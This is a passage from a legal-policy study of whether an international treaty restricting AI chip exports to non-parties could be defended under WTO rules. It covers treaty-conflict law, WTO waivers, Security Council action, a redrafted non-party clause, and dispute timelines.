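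Under such a system, no panel would have to decide whether AI is an emergency. If a party's ban cost State A's economy $2 billion a year, State A could raise its tariffs on that party's cars or wine until the party lost about as much. Someone would still have to settle the amount, and valuing chips a country never received is much harder than counting the exports it lost to a tariff.

Rebalancing would work badly for small countries, because their tariffs would hurt their own consumers more than they would hurt a large exporter. It would also do the most harm to the few countries that make chips, which would already have given up their sales to non-parties and might become less willing to join the treaty. Rebalancing would not get State B any chips, but it would cost the parties money to exclude a country that posed little danger. This would give them a reason to exempt State B, whereas the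 security exception gives them none.

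## Legal cover from outside the exceptions: treaty conflict rules, waivers and the Security Council

A party that cannot rely on the GATT's exceptions might argue that the AI treaty overrides the GATT. Under the general law of treaties, that argument is weak against State A because State A never agreed to the AI treaty. Governments can also change what WTO rules require or ask the United Nations Security Council to act, but State A or a powerful ally could block most of these options.

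### Which treaty prevails

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, sets out whom a treaty binds and what happens when two treaties conflict. The United States has never joined it, but governments and courts treat most of its rules as customary law, which binds even states outside the convention.

Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent. The AI treaty therefore cannot take away State A's right to complain at the WTO.

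Article 30(4) covers two treaties on the same subject whose memberships only partly overlap. Which treaty governs depends on the pair of states. Suppose Country X and Country Y belong to both the WTO and the AI treaty. Between them, the AI treaty prevails over any conflicting WTO rule because it is later. State A belongs only to the WTO, so the WTO Agreement governs its trade with Country X. Country X then owes the other AI treaty parties a duty to withhold chips from State A and owes State A a duty to allow their sale, and Article 30 does not release it from either duty.

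The Montreal Protocol dates from 1987, seven years before governments signed the WTO Agreement. Read literally, Article 30 would therefore favour the WTO rules, even between two parties to the Protocol. An AI treaty would have the advantage of being newer than the WTO Agreement.

Article 41 lets some parties to a treaty modify it among themselves, but only if they leave the other parties' rights intact and the treaty does not prohibit the change. Members of the AI treaty could use it to let one another refuse sales of chip-making equipment, but not to agree that State A should lose its chips.

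A WTO panel might not accept that the treaty changes WTO rules, even between the treaty's own parties. Peru defended a levy on farm imports by arguing that its free-trade agreement with Guatemala had modified the WTO rules between them. The Appellate Body replied in 2015 that the WTO agreements have their own provisions on amendments, waivers and regional trade deals, which take precedence over Article 41. A party that sued another over the treaty's restrictions might be breaking its commitments, but the panel could still rule in its favour.

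International law also allows countermeasures, in which a state suspends an obligation to make another state stop breaking the law. Mexico made a similar argument when it defended a tax on soft drinks as a response to American breaches of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The Appellate Body rejected it in 2006, partly because panels would have had to judge disputes that arose outside the WTO. In *Trade Countermeasures for Breaches of International Law Outside the WTO*, Azaria (2022) argues that WTO members never gave up this right and that panels could check whether a government had used it properly. If so, the parties to the AI treaty might lawfully cut off trade with a WTO member that joined the treaty and then broke it. They could not do the same to State A, because staying out of the treaty does not breach any obligation.

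### Reading the GATT in the light of other treaties

Even if a treaty cannot override the GATT, it might still influence how a panel interprets the GATT. Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention requires an interpreter to take into account relevant rules of international law "applicable in the relations between the parties". Lawyers disagree about whether "the parties" means every member of the WTO or only the governments in the dispute.

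In 2006, the WTO panel in *EC – Biotech* chose the first reading, holding that it had to take account of a treaty only if the treaty applied among all WTO members. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained about Europe's slow approval of genetically modified crops, and the European Communities cited the Convention on Biological Diversity and its protocol on biosafety. The United States had not ratified the convention, and none of the three complainants had ratified the protocol.

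Almost no treaty could meet that test, because WTO membership is open to customs territories that cannot join most treaties. An AI treaty closed to Territory C would fail the test even if every state ratified it.

The panel did say it could consult other treaties, as it would a dictionary, to establish the ordinary meaning of a word. The Appellate Body had gone further in the 1998 shrimp case, where it used several environmental treaties, not all of them ratified by the United States, to decide that "exhaustible natural resources" include living animals. The two rulings are compatible if the panel's concerns what a panel must consider and the Appellate Body's concerns what a panel may consider. In a 2011 ruling on subsidies to Airbus, the Appellate Body called for "a delicate balance" between respecting one member's other obligations and reading WTO law consistently for all members.

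An AI treaty could therefore help persuade a panel that governments regard advanced AI as a danger to human life, but it could not make "all third countries" in GATT Article XIII mean "all parties to the AI treaty". Azaria similarly objects that reading the law of countermeasures into the security exception would replace the exception's text rather than interpret it.

### The 1996 report and the Doha mandate

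WTO members have tried twice to settle how their rules apply to environmental treaties. Their Committee on Trade and Environment adopted its first report on 8 November 1996. According to the report (WTO 1996), some members doubted whether discriminatory restrictions on non-parties were lawful, particularly those aimed at problems outside the restricting country's territory.

The European Communities proposed adding environmental treaties to Article XX. Under the proposal, a panel would presume that a measure taken under a specific provision of such a treaty was necessary, provided that the treaty was open to all concerned governments, including those with a lot of trade at stake, and reflected their interests. If members had adopted this rule and extended it to AI treaties, State A would have lost its best argument, that a milder measure would do. The chapeau would still have applied, so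 State B could have complained of unjustifiable discrimination.

Another proposal would have let non-parties sue but given panels a list of criteria: whether the negotiations had been open on equitable terms, whether countries from different regions and levels of development had taken part, and whether both producers and consumers of the restricted goods were represented. A treaty written by the main chip producers might have failed the last criterion. A more cautious proposal was to make no allowance yet for measures against non-parties, on the grounds that it would be premature.

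Opponents feared that such changes would create a loophole for protectionism. Shahin, who helped negotiate the report's conclusions, described the same fear among developing countries, which were otherwise keenly interested in protecting the environment.

The committee left the rules as they were. According to a later WTO summary, it advised future treaty negotiators to take "particular care" over trade measures against non-parties. In a dispute, State A could cite that advice as a warning the parties had ignored. The parties could answer that governments don't advise care over something they consider forbidden.

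The second attempt was the Doha negotiations of 2001, whose mandate left out the rights of non-parties (the WTO's *Compilation of Submissions Under Paragraph 31(i) of the Doha Declaration*).

This confined the talks to the easier part of the problem. The 1996 report had already concluded that parties were unlikely to sue one another over measures they had all agreed to. WTO minutes show that the European Communities later asked members only to reconfirm some basic principles, but the negotiations never produced an agreement. State A could point out that ministers deliberately protected non-parties' rights, but that protection limited what the negotiators could change and did not decide what those rights were.

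### The waiver for conflict diamonds

A waiver is a decision by WTO members to suspend an obligation for a stated purpose and period. Members have granted one for a scheme's ban on trade with non-participants, even though the scheme was not a treaty.

Rebel groups in Angola, Sierra Leone and elsewhere paid for weapons by selling rough diamonds. African producer countries started the Kimberley Process in 2000 to stop this trade, and governments adopted its certification scheme on 5 November 2002. Under the scheme, participants should ship rough diamonds only with a certificate and should not trade them with non-participants. Feichtner (2008) explains in *The Waiver Power of the WTO* that governments chose "should" because they did not intend the scheme to be legally binding. Participants therefore could not have argued that the scheme prevailed over the GATT as a later treaty.

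Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone asked for a waiver for the Kimberley diamond scheme near the end of 2002. By the time the WTO's goods council backed it on 26 February 2003, eleven members wanted to be covered, according to Rediff's *WTO waiver for Kimberly norm on diamond trade* (2003). The General Council, which represents all members between ministerial conferences, granted the waiver on 15 May and backdated it to 1 January, the day the scheme started.

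The decision suspended GATT Articles I, XI and XIII, the same three that a chip ban would breach. It covered only measures consistent with the scheme and necessary to stop trade with non-participants. Any other WTO member could gain the same protection by notifying the WTO. The decision was due to expire at the end of 2006.

The United States treated this protection as essential. Its Clean Diamond Trade Act could take effect only once the president had certified that either a WTO waiver or a binding Security Council decision was in force. President Bush certified this on 29 July 2003, in the White House's *Presidential Letter* (2003). The act would lapse whenever the waiver did, unless the Security Council had acted.

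Other governments were less sure they needed a waiver, because they thought the exceptions already covered the ban. The decision left that question open and gave legal certainty as the reason for the waiver. Parties to an AI treaty would want similar wording, since requesting a waiver can look like admitting that the ban is otherwise unlawful.

WTO members have extended the waiver for the Kimberley diamond scheme four times, most recently on 16 December 2024. It now runs until 31 December 2030 and names 21 members, counting the European Union as one, according to the WTO's *Annual Report*. By March 2025 the scheme had 60 participants representing 86 countries (UN General Assembly, *The role of diamonds in fuelling conflict*, 2025). The United Arab Emirates chaired the scheme in 2024 and was one of the eleven members that requested the waiver in 2003, but it is not on the latest list. Participants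 not covered by the waiver would have to rely on the exceptions if a non-participant sued them.

### Why a chip waiver would be harder to get

A waiver needs the same three-quarters majority as an authoritative interpretation, so 42 members could defeat one in a vote. But in November 1995 members agreed to seek consensus on waivers first and to vote only if they could not reach it. Feichtner reports that they then granted every waiver by consensus. Consensus requires that no member at the meeting formally objects, so in practice State A could block the waiver alone by objecting.

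State B could object too, and might offer to support the waiver if it included a compliance exemption. Territory C could also object. The parties might keep it out of the treaty's meetings, but they would need it not to object in the General Council.

Nobody used this power against the diamond waiver, probably because few governments wanted to defend a trade that paid for civil wars. Governments outside an AI treaty would have more reason to use it, because they would have far more to lose from a waiver.

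Even widely supported decisions can fail. The moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions lapsed in 2026. According to Kanth's *WTO* (2025), India had rejected an extension the previous December. Türkiye announced in May that it would support one, but members still did not reach consensus (WTO's *General Council chair outlines next steps to build on momentum* (2026)). At the 2024 meeting that extended the diamond waiver, a planned decision on fishing subsidies was no longer on the agenda. Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024) records Canada's relief that members could "still achieve consensus on something", referring to the staff pension plan.

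The parties could call for a vote, since the 1995 decision allows any member to ask for one. A vote would help a treaty backed by 130 WTO members, but one backed by 100 would still need votes from non-parties. Many governments might also oppose voting on principle, because they would not want to be outvoted next time.

Timing would be less of a problem. The WTO's rules give the relevant council up to 90 days to consider a request, and the diamond waiver took about six months in all. The 12 months in the example clause would probably be enough if nobody objected.

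The waiver would need careful wording, because the Appellate Body reads waivers narrowly. The diamond decision covers only goods, so a copy of it would not protect restrictions on cloud computing, or on model weights sent over the internet if a panel treated them as a service. The parties would also have to ask the services council to consider a GATS waiver.

A waiver must also have an end date, and members review it every year if it lasts more than a year. If the parties got six years at a time, as the diamond scheme has, State A could block the waiver at each renewal. Some proposals in the 1996 report tried to solve this problem, including one to renew waivers for environmental treaties automatically unless circumstances changed.

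Governments disagreed in 1996 about whether waivers suited treaties. Supporters thought the strict conditions for a waiver protected non-parties, and they expected a treaty with broad international backing to win approval easily. Critics replied that negotiators could not plan around such an uncertain decision, and that a refusal would leave governments bound by two incompatible sets of rules. Feichtner views waivers more favourably, arguing that conflicts between rules usually reflect competing interests and that governments should resolve them through open political debate. This seems right in principle, but a debate in which any participant can veto the result favours governments that are content with the existing rules, as State A would be.

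A waiver would also leave room for a non-violation claim, in which a member argues that a lawful measure has deprived it of a benefit it reasonably expected from the agreements. State A might bring such a claim if a party had promised low tariffs or open trade in chips. If State A won, the party might have to offer compensation but would not have to lift the ban.

### An agreed interpretation or an amendment

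A three-quarters majority could also adopt an authoritative interpretation, which would bind every member. Members might declare, for example, that Article XX(b) covers export restrictions required by a treaty on catastrophic AI risk. They may not use an interpretation to amend the rules, so it could clarify an existing exception but not create a new one. Feichtner found that members had adopted no such interpretations by 2008, and the United States has not obtained the one it requested on the security exception.

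An amendment could add a new exception to Article XX. If members could not agree to propose one, two-thirds of them (111) could vote to propose it. It would take effect once two-thirds had accepted it, but only for the members that had accepted it. State A could decline and keep its old rights. Every member would have to accept a change to the most-favoured-nation rule itself.

The WTO Agreement gives the majority one way to press a member that refuses an amendment. Three-quarters of members may declare the amendment so important that anyone who has not accepted it by a deadline must leave the WTO or get the others' consent to stay. Members have never used this power, and threatening to expel State A over chips could harm the WTO more than the original dispute would.

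Amendments are also slow. In August 2003 members granted a waiver to help poor countries import cheap copies of patented medicines, and in December 2005 they agreed to make it permanent by amending the WTO's intellectual property agreement. The amendment took effect in January 2017, more than eleven years later. In December 2025 members were still discussing another extension of the deadline for accepting it. The waiver protected governments in the meantime, and an AI treaty would need a similar waiver while any amendment was pending.

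### Priority clauses in trade agreements

Some trade agreements contain rules on which obligation prevails when they conflict with an environmental treaty. Article 104 of NAFTA, which took effect in 1994, gave priority to the specific trade obligations in CITES and the Montreal Protocol. If a government had several equally effective and reasonably available ways to comply with those obligations, it had to choose the one least inconsistent with NAFTA.

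Article 104 also listed the Basel Convention, but gave it priority only once it was in force for all three countries. The United States never joined, so the clause gave no priority to Canada's and Mexico's duty under the convention to restrict waste trade with the United States as a non-party.

The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement replaced NAFTA in July 2020. Article 1.3 allows a government to take a measure to comply with any of seven listed environmental agreements, even if the measure conflicts with the trade agreement, provided that its primary purpose is not disguised protection. The list includes CITES and the Montreal Protocol but not the Basel Convention. The three countries can add other environmental or conservation agreements, but an AI treaty would probably not qualify.

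A priority clause binds only the governments that sign it, and it does not control what a WTO panel decides. It would be useful if State B had a free-trade agreement with a party, because State B could otherwise sue under that agreement as well as at the WTO. The parties could offer State A a trade deal with such a clause, but State A would have to agree and could ask for chips in return. A deal could also take years; NAFTA took about two and a half from the start of negotiations to its entry into force.

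### A decision by the Security Council

The Security Council can override a non-party's objection to a trade ban. GATT Article XXI(c) allows a WTO member to take any action "in pursuance of its obligations under the United Nations Charter" to maintain international peace and security. Unlike Article XXI(b), it does not require the member to fit its measure into a list of military goods or emergencies. Under Article 103 of the Charter, UN members' Charter obligations prevail over their obligations under any other treaty.

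The Council would first have to decide that some use of AI threatened international peace, and then order states to stop the exports. It ordered embargoes this way on diamonds that the governments of Angola (1998) and Sierra Leone (2000) had not certified. In January 2003 it strongly supported the Kimberley scheme but did not order anyone to stop trading with non-participants, so participants still wanted the WTO waiver. A resolution that merely praised an AI treaty would give similarly weak cover, because the parties' duty to withhold chips would still come from the treaty, not the Charter.

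A Security Council decision needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The Council can act quickly when those five agree. In August 1990 it banned nearly all trade with Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait. A rule against a general danger takes longer. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, about seven months after President Bush proposed such a measure. The resolution required every state to control materials that could be used in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

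Resolution 1540 may be the better model for AI, because the Security Council applied it to all states without accusing any of them. A similar resolution could require State A to adopt AI controls and forbid chip exports to any country without them. Under that wording, State B would keep its supply even if it never joined the treaty. Even if Territory C did not belong to the UN, Article XXI(c) would protect a party that Territory C sued, because the exception is part of the GATT.

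The political difficulty is that a permanent member could veto the resolution if it stayed out of the AI treaty or wanted to protect State A. If all five had joined, the treaty would already include the United States and China and would probably depend less on legal cover. The resolution would still be useful if a smaller non-party brought a case.

| Route | Formal requirement | Who could block it | Time taken in practice | Effect on State A |
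|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO waiver | 125 of 166 members | Any one member by consensus; 42 in a vote | About six months for diamonds | Suspends the listed rules until the waiver expires |
| Agreed interpretation | 125 of 166 members | 42 members in a vote | None adopted by 2008 | Binds it |
| New exception in Article XX | Acceptance by 111 members | 56 members; State A can refuse for itself | More than 11 years for the medicines amendment | None unless it accepts |
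| Priority clause in a trade agreement | Agreement of every signatory | Any signatory | About two and a half years for NAFTA | None unless it signs |
| Security Council decision | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | Any permanent member, or any seven members | Four days for Iraq, seven months for Resolution 1540 | Gives the parties a defence under the GATT |

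## Drafting a non-party clause that can be defended

State A could block most legal protections outside the GATT's exceptions, so the parties to an AI treaty should expect to defend their trade restrictions under Article XX. Whether that defense succeeds depends largely on how negotiators word the treaty, years before any dispute. Most of the wording that helps the defense also makes the restrictions narrower, slower or more expensive to run.

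### Membership or conduct as the trigger

A clause can withhold chips from countries that have not joined the treaty, or from countries that do not control AI. The example clause withholds them from countries that have not joined, and for that reason it would probably not survive a challenge by State B. Belfield's proposed chip agreement mostly withholds chips based on whether a country controls AI.

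A conduct test would still breach GATT Article I, but the breach would be much easier to excuse because the restriction would depend on the danger. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-parties but exempts those that comply with its controls. It might be better to apply the conduct test to every destination, including parties. A party that had not yet passed its AI laws would then get no chips either, and State B could not complain that the treaty supplied countries with worse controls than its own. Some governments would dislike this because ratifying the treaty would no longer guarantee their supply.

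Any exemption for compliant outsiders weakens the incentive to join. State B could keep its controls, buy its chips and leave others to pay for the treaty's inspectors. The treaty could preserve some of that incentive by limiting regulatory aid and votes on its rules to parties. In the earlier example of ten countries, an outsider that met the standards would keep its trade but pay the full $50 million a year for its controls, while a party would pay $10 million. The most-favoured-nation rule covers advantages for products, so it probably does not prohibit either restriction.

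The exemption also requires somebody to inspect a state that has accepted no inspections. There is a nuclear precedent. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect particular facilities and materials, though not their weapons programmes. The agency concluded that the inspected facilities and materials had remained in peaceful use in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Similar inspections for AI would show how State B used its imported chips, but not what it did with chips it had made or smuggled in.

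### Licences, thresholds and limits at home

A licence with a presumption of denial would stop nearly as many sales as a ban, and it would still breach Article XI. But officials would have to review each shipment, which would help a party defend the measure under both sets of exceptions. Under Article XX, the party could show that a supervised hospital in State A had a way to get chips. Under the military-supply provision of Article XXI, it would have a record of why it thought a particular buyer was supplying an army. The party would need enough staff to judge the applications, and chip companies would constantly press it to approve them. If officials never approved any, a panel would probably treat the licence as a ban.

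Drafters should also leave out whatever they do not need, starting with the ban on cloud computing, which supervision of customers could replace.

A clause covering chips needs a quantity threshold. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would regulate any linked group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the most the draft treaty allows for training one model. Exempting smaller purchases would spare most universities and small companies in State A, and the parties could explain to a panel how they had chosen the number.

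A hundred front companies could each buy 16 chips, so the threshold has to apply to the combined purchases of an end user and its affiliates. The threshold will also go out of date. Scher and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If that continued for three years, 16 chips could then train a model that takes 432 today.

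The parties should accept at home the same limits they impose on non-parties. The draft treaty requires them to put all groups of chips above the threshold in declared sites, open to inspectors, within 120 days. A party with such a rule could tell a panel that it asks no more of State A than of its own companies. Thailand could not make that argument for its ban on foreign cigarettes. The limits would most burden countries with large AI industries, whose governments might prefer a treaty that restrained only outsiders, but that treaty would be very hard to defend.

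### Notice and open accession

The example clause's 12 months of notice would be reasonable if parties had the same 12 months to introduce their own controls. If developing countries that join the treaty get longer, developing countries outside it should get the same extra time.

A long notice period lets outsiders stock up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest current plan for a gigawatt data centre, which would use about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces, allows 12 months for construction. Developers have built a smaller one in about four months. The parties could limit stockpiling by capping sales to each destination at their recent level during the notice period. The cap would itself be a quantitative restriction, but a fairly mild one, and members are already expected under Article XIII to divide quotas roughly according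 to past trade.

Equal terms of accession would be harder for the great powers to accept. In the draft treaty, the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, and an amendment binds every party once their executive council agrees to it. Other parties may only recommend changes. State A could argue that joining would bind it to rules it could not help write.

An equal vote for every party would answer that complaint, but it could slow urgent decisions, and the two powers might refuse to sign. Drafters could let a small council act alone in emergencies and require a wider vote for lasting changes. The draft already lets the head of the technical body change some thresholds immediately, for up to thirty days, if waiting would be dangerous.

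### Who decides that an outsider complies

Experts should decide by a deadline whether State B complies, and their decision should come with written reasons and a right of appeal. The first American shrimp programme failed partly because it lacked a fair procedure like this. If one government could veto the finding, State B might lose its supply of chips over an unrelated quarrel, and a party that refused to sell would have no safety reason to give a panel. Governments will not want to give up that veto over a strategic technology. They could keep a narrower right to refuse a particular sale if they had evidence that the buyer would divert the chips.

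State B could provide the same evidence that parties provide. Under the draft treaty, each party gives the technical body a register of the locations, types and quantities of chips in its large groups of chips, and updates it every 90 days. Each party must also open a suspected site within 24 hours when the council calls an inspection.

No register can prove that a country has no hidden chips. Scher and colleagues think governments could find a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Parties could hide small groups as easily as State B could, so the experts should not demand more certainty from State B than a party could offer.

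### States that join, stock up and leave

A government could meet the standard for a few years, buy heavily and then drop its controls. A party would do this by withdrawing from the treaty, and a compliant non-party by repealing its laws.

A notice period would not be enough to prevent it. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 28 hours. That limit is low, since some models had exceeded it by 2025, but even a training run a hundred times larger would take only about four months.

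Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, so that parties could react quickly if an outsider were catching up with them. Scher and colleagues require 12 months, during which the departing state must hand over or permanently disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond earlier treaties, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

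Other provisions would reduce what a departing state could take with it. The draft treaty tracks each new chip until its owner installs it at a declared site, and lets the council limit annual production so that nobody can stockpile chips. Scher and colleagues also mention killswitches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's data centres, and chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their approval. Either could work without the departing state's help, but the draft requires neither, and few governments would want foreign rivals to be able to switch off computers that their hospitals and banks depend on. Secure versions might also take two to five years to develop.

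The same exit rules should apply to State B if it buys chips without joining. Otherwise it could leave more easily than a party, which would give the parties a genuine safety reason to refuse it chips.

### Review and expiry

The draft treaty has no end date but calls for a review conference every three years. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements, including the Montreal Protocol, and found none that set conditions for its own termination. Finke proposes a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when governments could safely relax the limits.

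An expiry date would make the trade restriction easier to defend in a dispute because the parties would regularly have to show that it was still necessary. But Finke warns that developers who expected the limits to end could prepare for that date, and companies could lobby against renewal. A majority of parties should therefore be able to renew the restriction, so that one government under pressure from its chip industry could not block renewal.

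### Taiwan and other territories that cannot join

Territory C's real counterpart is Taiwan, a WTO member that cannot join most treaties. If an AI treaty cut Taiwan off from foreign chip-making machines, the parties would soon run short of chips.

British officials considered a similar problem in 1993, while Taiwan was negotiating to join the GATT. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with "any State not party". Ian Fletcher of the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) compared two readings in a letter to the Foreign Office, *Montreal Protocol* (1993). Either Taiwan was not a state, so the ban did not apply to it, or it was outside the protocol, so the trade had to stop. Fletcher preferred the first reading, with firmer measures in reserve in case Taiwan did not control CFCs properly. If it did control them, he wrote, a ban would be "gratuitous (and thus probably GATT-illegal)".

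Three weeks later Fletcher explained that Taiwan's treatment should depend on its policy because, for the purposes of the chapeau, a government's policy on CFCs "is a condition in this context". If Taiwan's policy fell short, GATT members could restrict trade with it as they did with other non-parties. They would have to do so if they were restricting trade with other GATT members for the same failings. This internal advice from one official has no legal authority, but it anticipated the reasoning of the shrimp rulings.

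In *Montreal Protocol*, Barrett (1993), a Foreign Office lawyer, considered the first reading legitimate but rather literal, and not fully in keeping with the protocol's environmental aims. The other reading could have led to an "unliftable ban" if the parties never agreed on how to treat Taiwan. Fletcher also noted that any later restriction on Taiwan would be unilateral because the protocol would not provide for it.

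European law made the problem worse by referring to "non-Parties" instead of states. The Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol* (1993) records how Britain tried to get the European Commission to adopt the protocol's wording. A June draft did so in four articles but, as Barrett pointed out, kept "non-Party" in a fifth, and Taiwan's trade could have depended on that word.

Taiwan did adopt controls. Its notification to the WTO describes its import permits and quotas as necessary to comply with the protocol. Hong Kong bans trade in ozone-depleting substances with non-parties, but its Environmental Protection Department's *Requirements and Procedure for Application of Environmental Permits/ Licences* says trade with Taiwan is acceptable.

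The Chemical Weapons Convention worked out worse for Taiwan. Taiwan's defence ministry said in December 1998 that it would follow the convention's rules, according to FAS's *Chemical Weapons*, but parties still had to stop selling Taiwan Schedule 2 chemicals in April 2000. Chou and Liu report in *Taiwan Considers Action to Lessen Impact on Industry of Chemical Weapons Convention* that the economics ministry considered seeking treatment as a signatory and allowing indirect imports from mainland China. It also considered advising companies to use weaker mixtures or buy from other non-parties.

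By 2007 China was the only acknowledged source of Taiwan's Schedule 2 imports, according to *CWC-Restricted Chemicals in Taiwan* (2007), a leaked cable from the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial American embassy. Taiwan's customs records showed about $5 million of these imports from January 2004 to October 2006. Makers of semiconductors and other electronics used the chemicals, partly for cleaning. China called the shipments "internal transfers", so in its view they were not exports to a non-party. It also supplied about half of Taiwan's Schedule 3 imports, partly because it was willing to accept end-use certificates from private industry associations when other parties required official ones.

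The ban therefore left much of the trade with a party that could not inspect the buyers, and gave that party power over Taiwan's chip industry. Taiwan avoided an acute shortage because it had stockpiles and some production of its own. Its officials were open to inspections by the United States and four other countries, but not by China.

Nuclear inspections are a better model. Taiwan left the IAEA in 1971, but the agency still makes routine and unannounced inspections there under a three-way agreement with the United States, according to *IAEA*, published by Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission. In its reporting, the IAEA mentions Taiwan in a footnote and adds that its wording expresses no opinion. An AI treaty could copy this approach only if a government that claimed Territory C could not veto the arrangement, and the draft treaty would allow China to do so.

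### The example clause redrafted

The following version assumes that the treaty limits AI training elsewhere in its text and has a technical body of experts and inspectors.

1. This article covers (a) AI chips, if one end user and its affiliates would receive more than 16 H100-equivalents in any 12 months; (b) the chip-making equipment listed in the annex; and (c) the weights of models that the technical body finds capable of causing mass casualties.
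2. From 12 months after this treaty enters into force, each party shall require a licence to transfer a covered item to any other state or separate customs territory, whether or not the recipient has joined the treaty.
3. A destination meets the standard if it (a) has AI controls comparable in effectiveness to this treaty's; (b) admits the technical body's inspectors; (c) controls re-exports; and (d) undertakes in writing to maintain these controls and obey paragraph 9.
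4. A party shall grant a licence for a destination that meets the standard, unless it has specific evidence of likely diversion. For equipment, it may also refuse if it has evidence that the destination will end its controls. It shall refuse all other licences, except for AI chips going to a named facility for which the operator and local authorities accept paragraphs 3(b) to 3(d). It shall give written reasons for every refusal.
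5. Parties shall allow cloud companies to serve customers from any destination, but shall require them to identify large customers and stop training that exceeds this treaty's limits.
6. Each party shall meet the standard in its own territory by the date in paragraph 2. Any developing country, whether or not a party, may take another 12 months to meet paragraph 3(a) if it already meets the rest.
7. Until the date in paragraph 2, no party shall sell more covered chips to a destination in a year than its highest annual sales there in the previous three years.
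8. Any state or separate customs territory may ask the technical body to find that it meets the standard. The body shall hear the applicant, decide within 90 days and publish its reasons. The applicant may appeal to independent experts. No party may veto the finding.
9. A recipient that intends to end its controls shall give 12 months' notice. Parties shall then stop supplying it with covered items. Before the notice expires, it shall place those it has imported under permanent inspection, return them for fair payment or disable them.
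10. Any state or separate customs territory with full control of its external trade may join on equal terms. One that cannot join may give the undertaking in paragraph 3(d) to the technical body. Neither step affects any government's position on its legal status.
11. Every three years the technical body shall publish its evidence that each restriction is still necessary. This article expires after six years unless a majority of parties renews it.

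This clause would still breach Article XI and probably Article I. No wording could save the chip restriction if a major producer stayed outside the treaty.

| Change | What it is for | Effect on the three outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and shorter list (paragraph 1) | Limits the harm to trade | Small buyers in all three can import chips freely |
| One conduct test for every destination (2 and 3) | Answers the discrimination objection | B and C can qualify without joining; A cannot until it adopts controls |
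| Licences for inspected facilities (4) | Offers a milder alternative to a ban | A can supply particular hospitals or universities, but cannot import equipment or weights |
| Supervised cloud computing (5) | Removes the ban that is hardest to justify | All three can rent computing power |
| Equal deadlines and limits at home (6) | Shows that parties accept the same burden | A loses its complaint that parties had more time or looser rules |
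| Temporary sales cap (7) | Prevents a rush to buy before licensing starts | All three can keep buying, but A cannot build up a large reserve |
| Expert findings without a veto (8) | Provides a fair hearing and protects against political refusals | B gets a decision it can enforce through an appeal; a hostile neighbour cannot block C |
| Exit rules (9) | Discourages states from stocking up and leaving | B and C must accept the same exit terms as parties |
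| Status-neutral accession (10) | Opens the treaty to territories | C can join, or give an equivalent undertaking if politics prevents it |
| Review and expiry (11) | Keeps the evidence of necessity current | A gets a regular chance to contest the evidence |

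## What happens if a non-party brings a case

Suppose the example clause takes effect and State A's companies can no longer buy AI chips. State A could complain to the WTO and, in theory, have a remedy in just under three years, but the result would depend heavily on which country it sued. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so several of the largest chip suppliers could avoid a binding ruling by appealing.

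### Who can sue, and whom

States A and B and Territory C are all WTO members, so each can bring a complaint under the *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*. A cloud company in State A that lost its supply, or a chip designer that lost a customer, would have to persuade a government to bring the case.

Territory C has a right to sue, even though it cannot join the treaty. Taiwan asked to take part in China's dispute with the United States over chip controls, and Pagán (2023), the American ambassador to the WTO, agreed. The letter called Taiwan a separate customs territory and noted that its companies had earned 26 per cent of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021.

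State A would have to choose which of the treaty's parties to sue. If States A and B and Territory C all complained about the same ban, a single panel should hear their complaints where feasible. This would help State A, because State B's exclusion strengthens State A's case.

### The timetable on paper and in practice

State A first asks the other government for consultations, which are confidential talks. If these fail, it can request a panel. The other government can block the first request, but a second succeeds unless every member present, including State A, agrees to refuse it. Brazil made its first request for a panel on new American tariffs on 24 November 2026, and the United States objected, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

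A panel normally has three members, and if the two sides cannot agree on them within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's director-general to choose them. The panel may request a report from outside experts, and seems likely to do so in a dispute about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. WTO members adopt the panel's report within 60 days of its circulation, unless one side appeals or all members agree to reject it.

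| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days, or 20 in urgent cases |
| Panel, from its creation to the circulation of its report | At most 9 months |
| Appeal | Normally 60 days, at most 90 |
| Compliance, from adoption of the report | 15 months as a guideline |
| Arbitration over the amount of retaliation | 60 days from the end of the compliance period |

Real cases take longer than the year or so that the time limits imply. China requested consultations with Türkiye over restrictions on electric vehicles on 8 October 2024, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), and the panel reported nearly 22 months later, on 28 July 2026. In the steel dispute, the panel report took more than four and a half years. China filed its complaint on 5 April 2018, according to *WTO Dispute Cases Related to U.S.-China Trade Conflict in Chronological Order* (2018), by Malaysia's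 trade ministry (MITI), and the panel reported in December 2022.

If State A's case took as long as the steel dispute, and the losing party then took 15 months to comply, State A would wait about six years for its chips. The chips it had tried to buy would be obsolete by then. State A would also get no remedy for those years, because WTO remedies normally cover only harm that continues after the compliance deadline.

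### Appeals into the void

WTO members fill seats on the Appellate Body by consensus, so a single government can block an appointment. The United States has done so since 2017. METI's *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body* describes how the Appellate Body members' terms then ran out one after another, until by December 2019 only one member was left, which is too few to hear an appeal because an appeal needs three.

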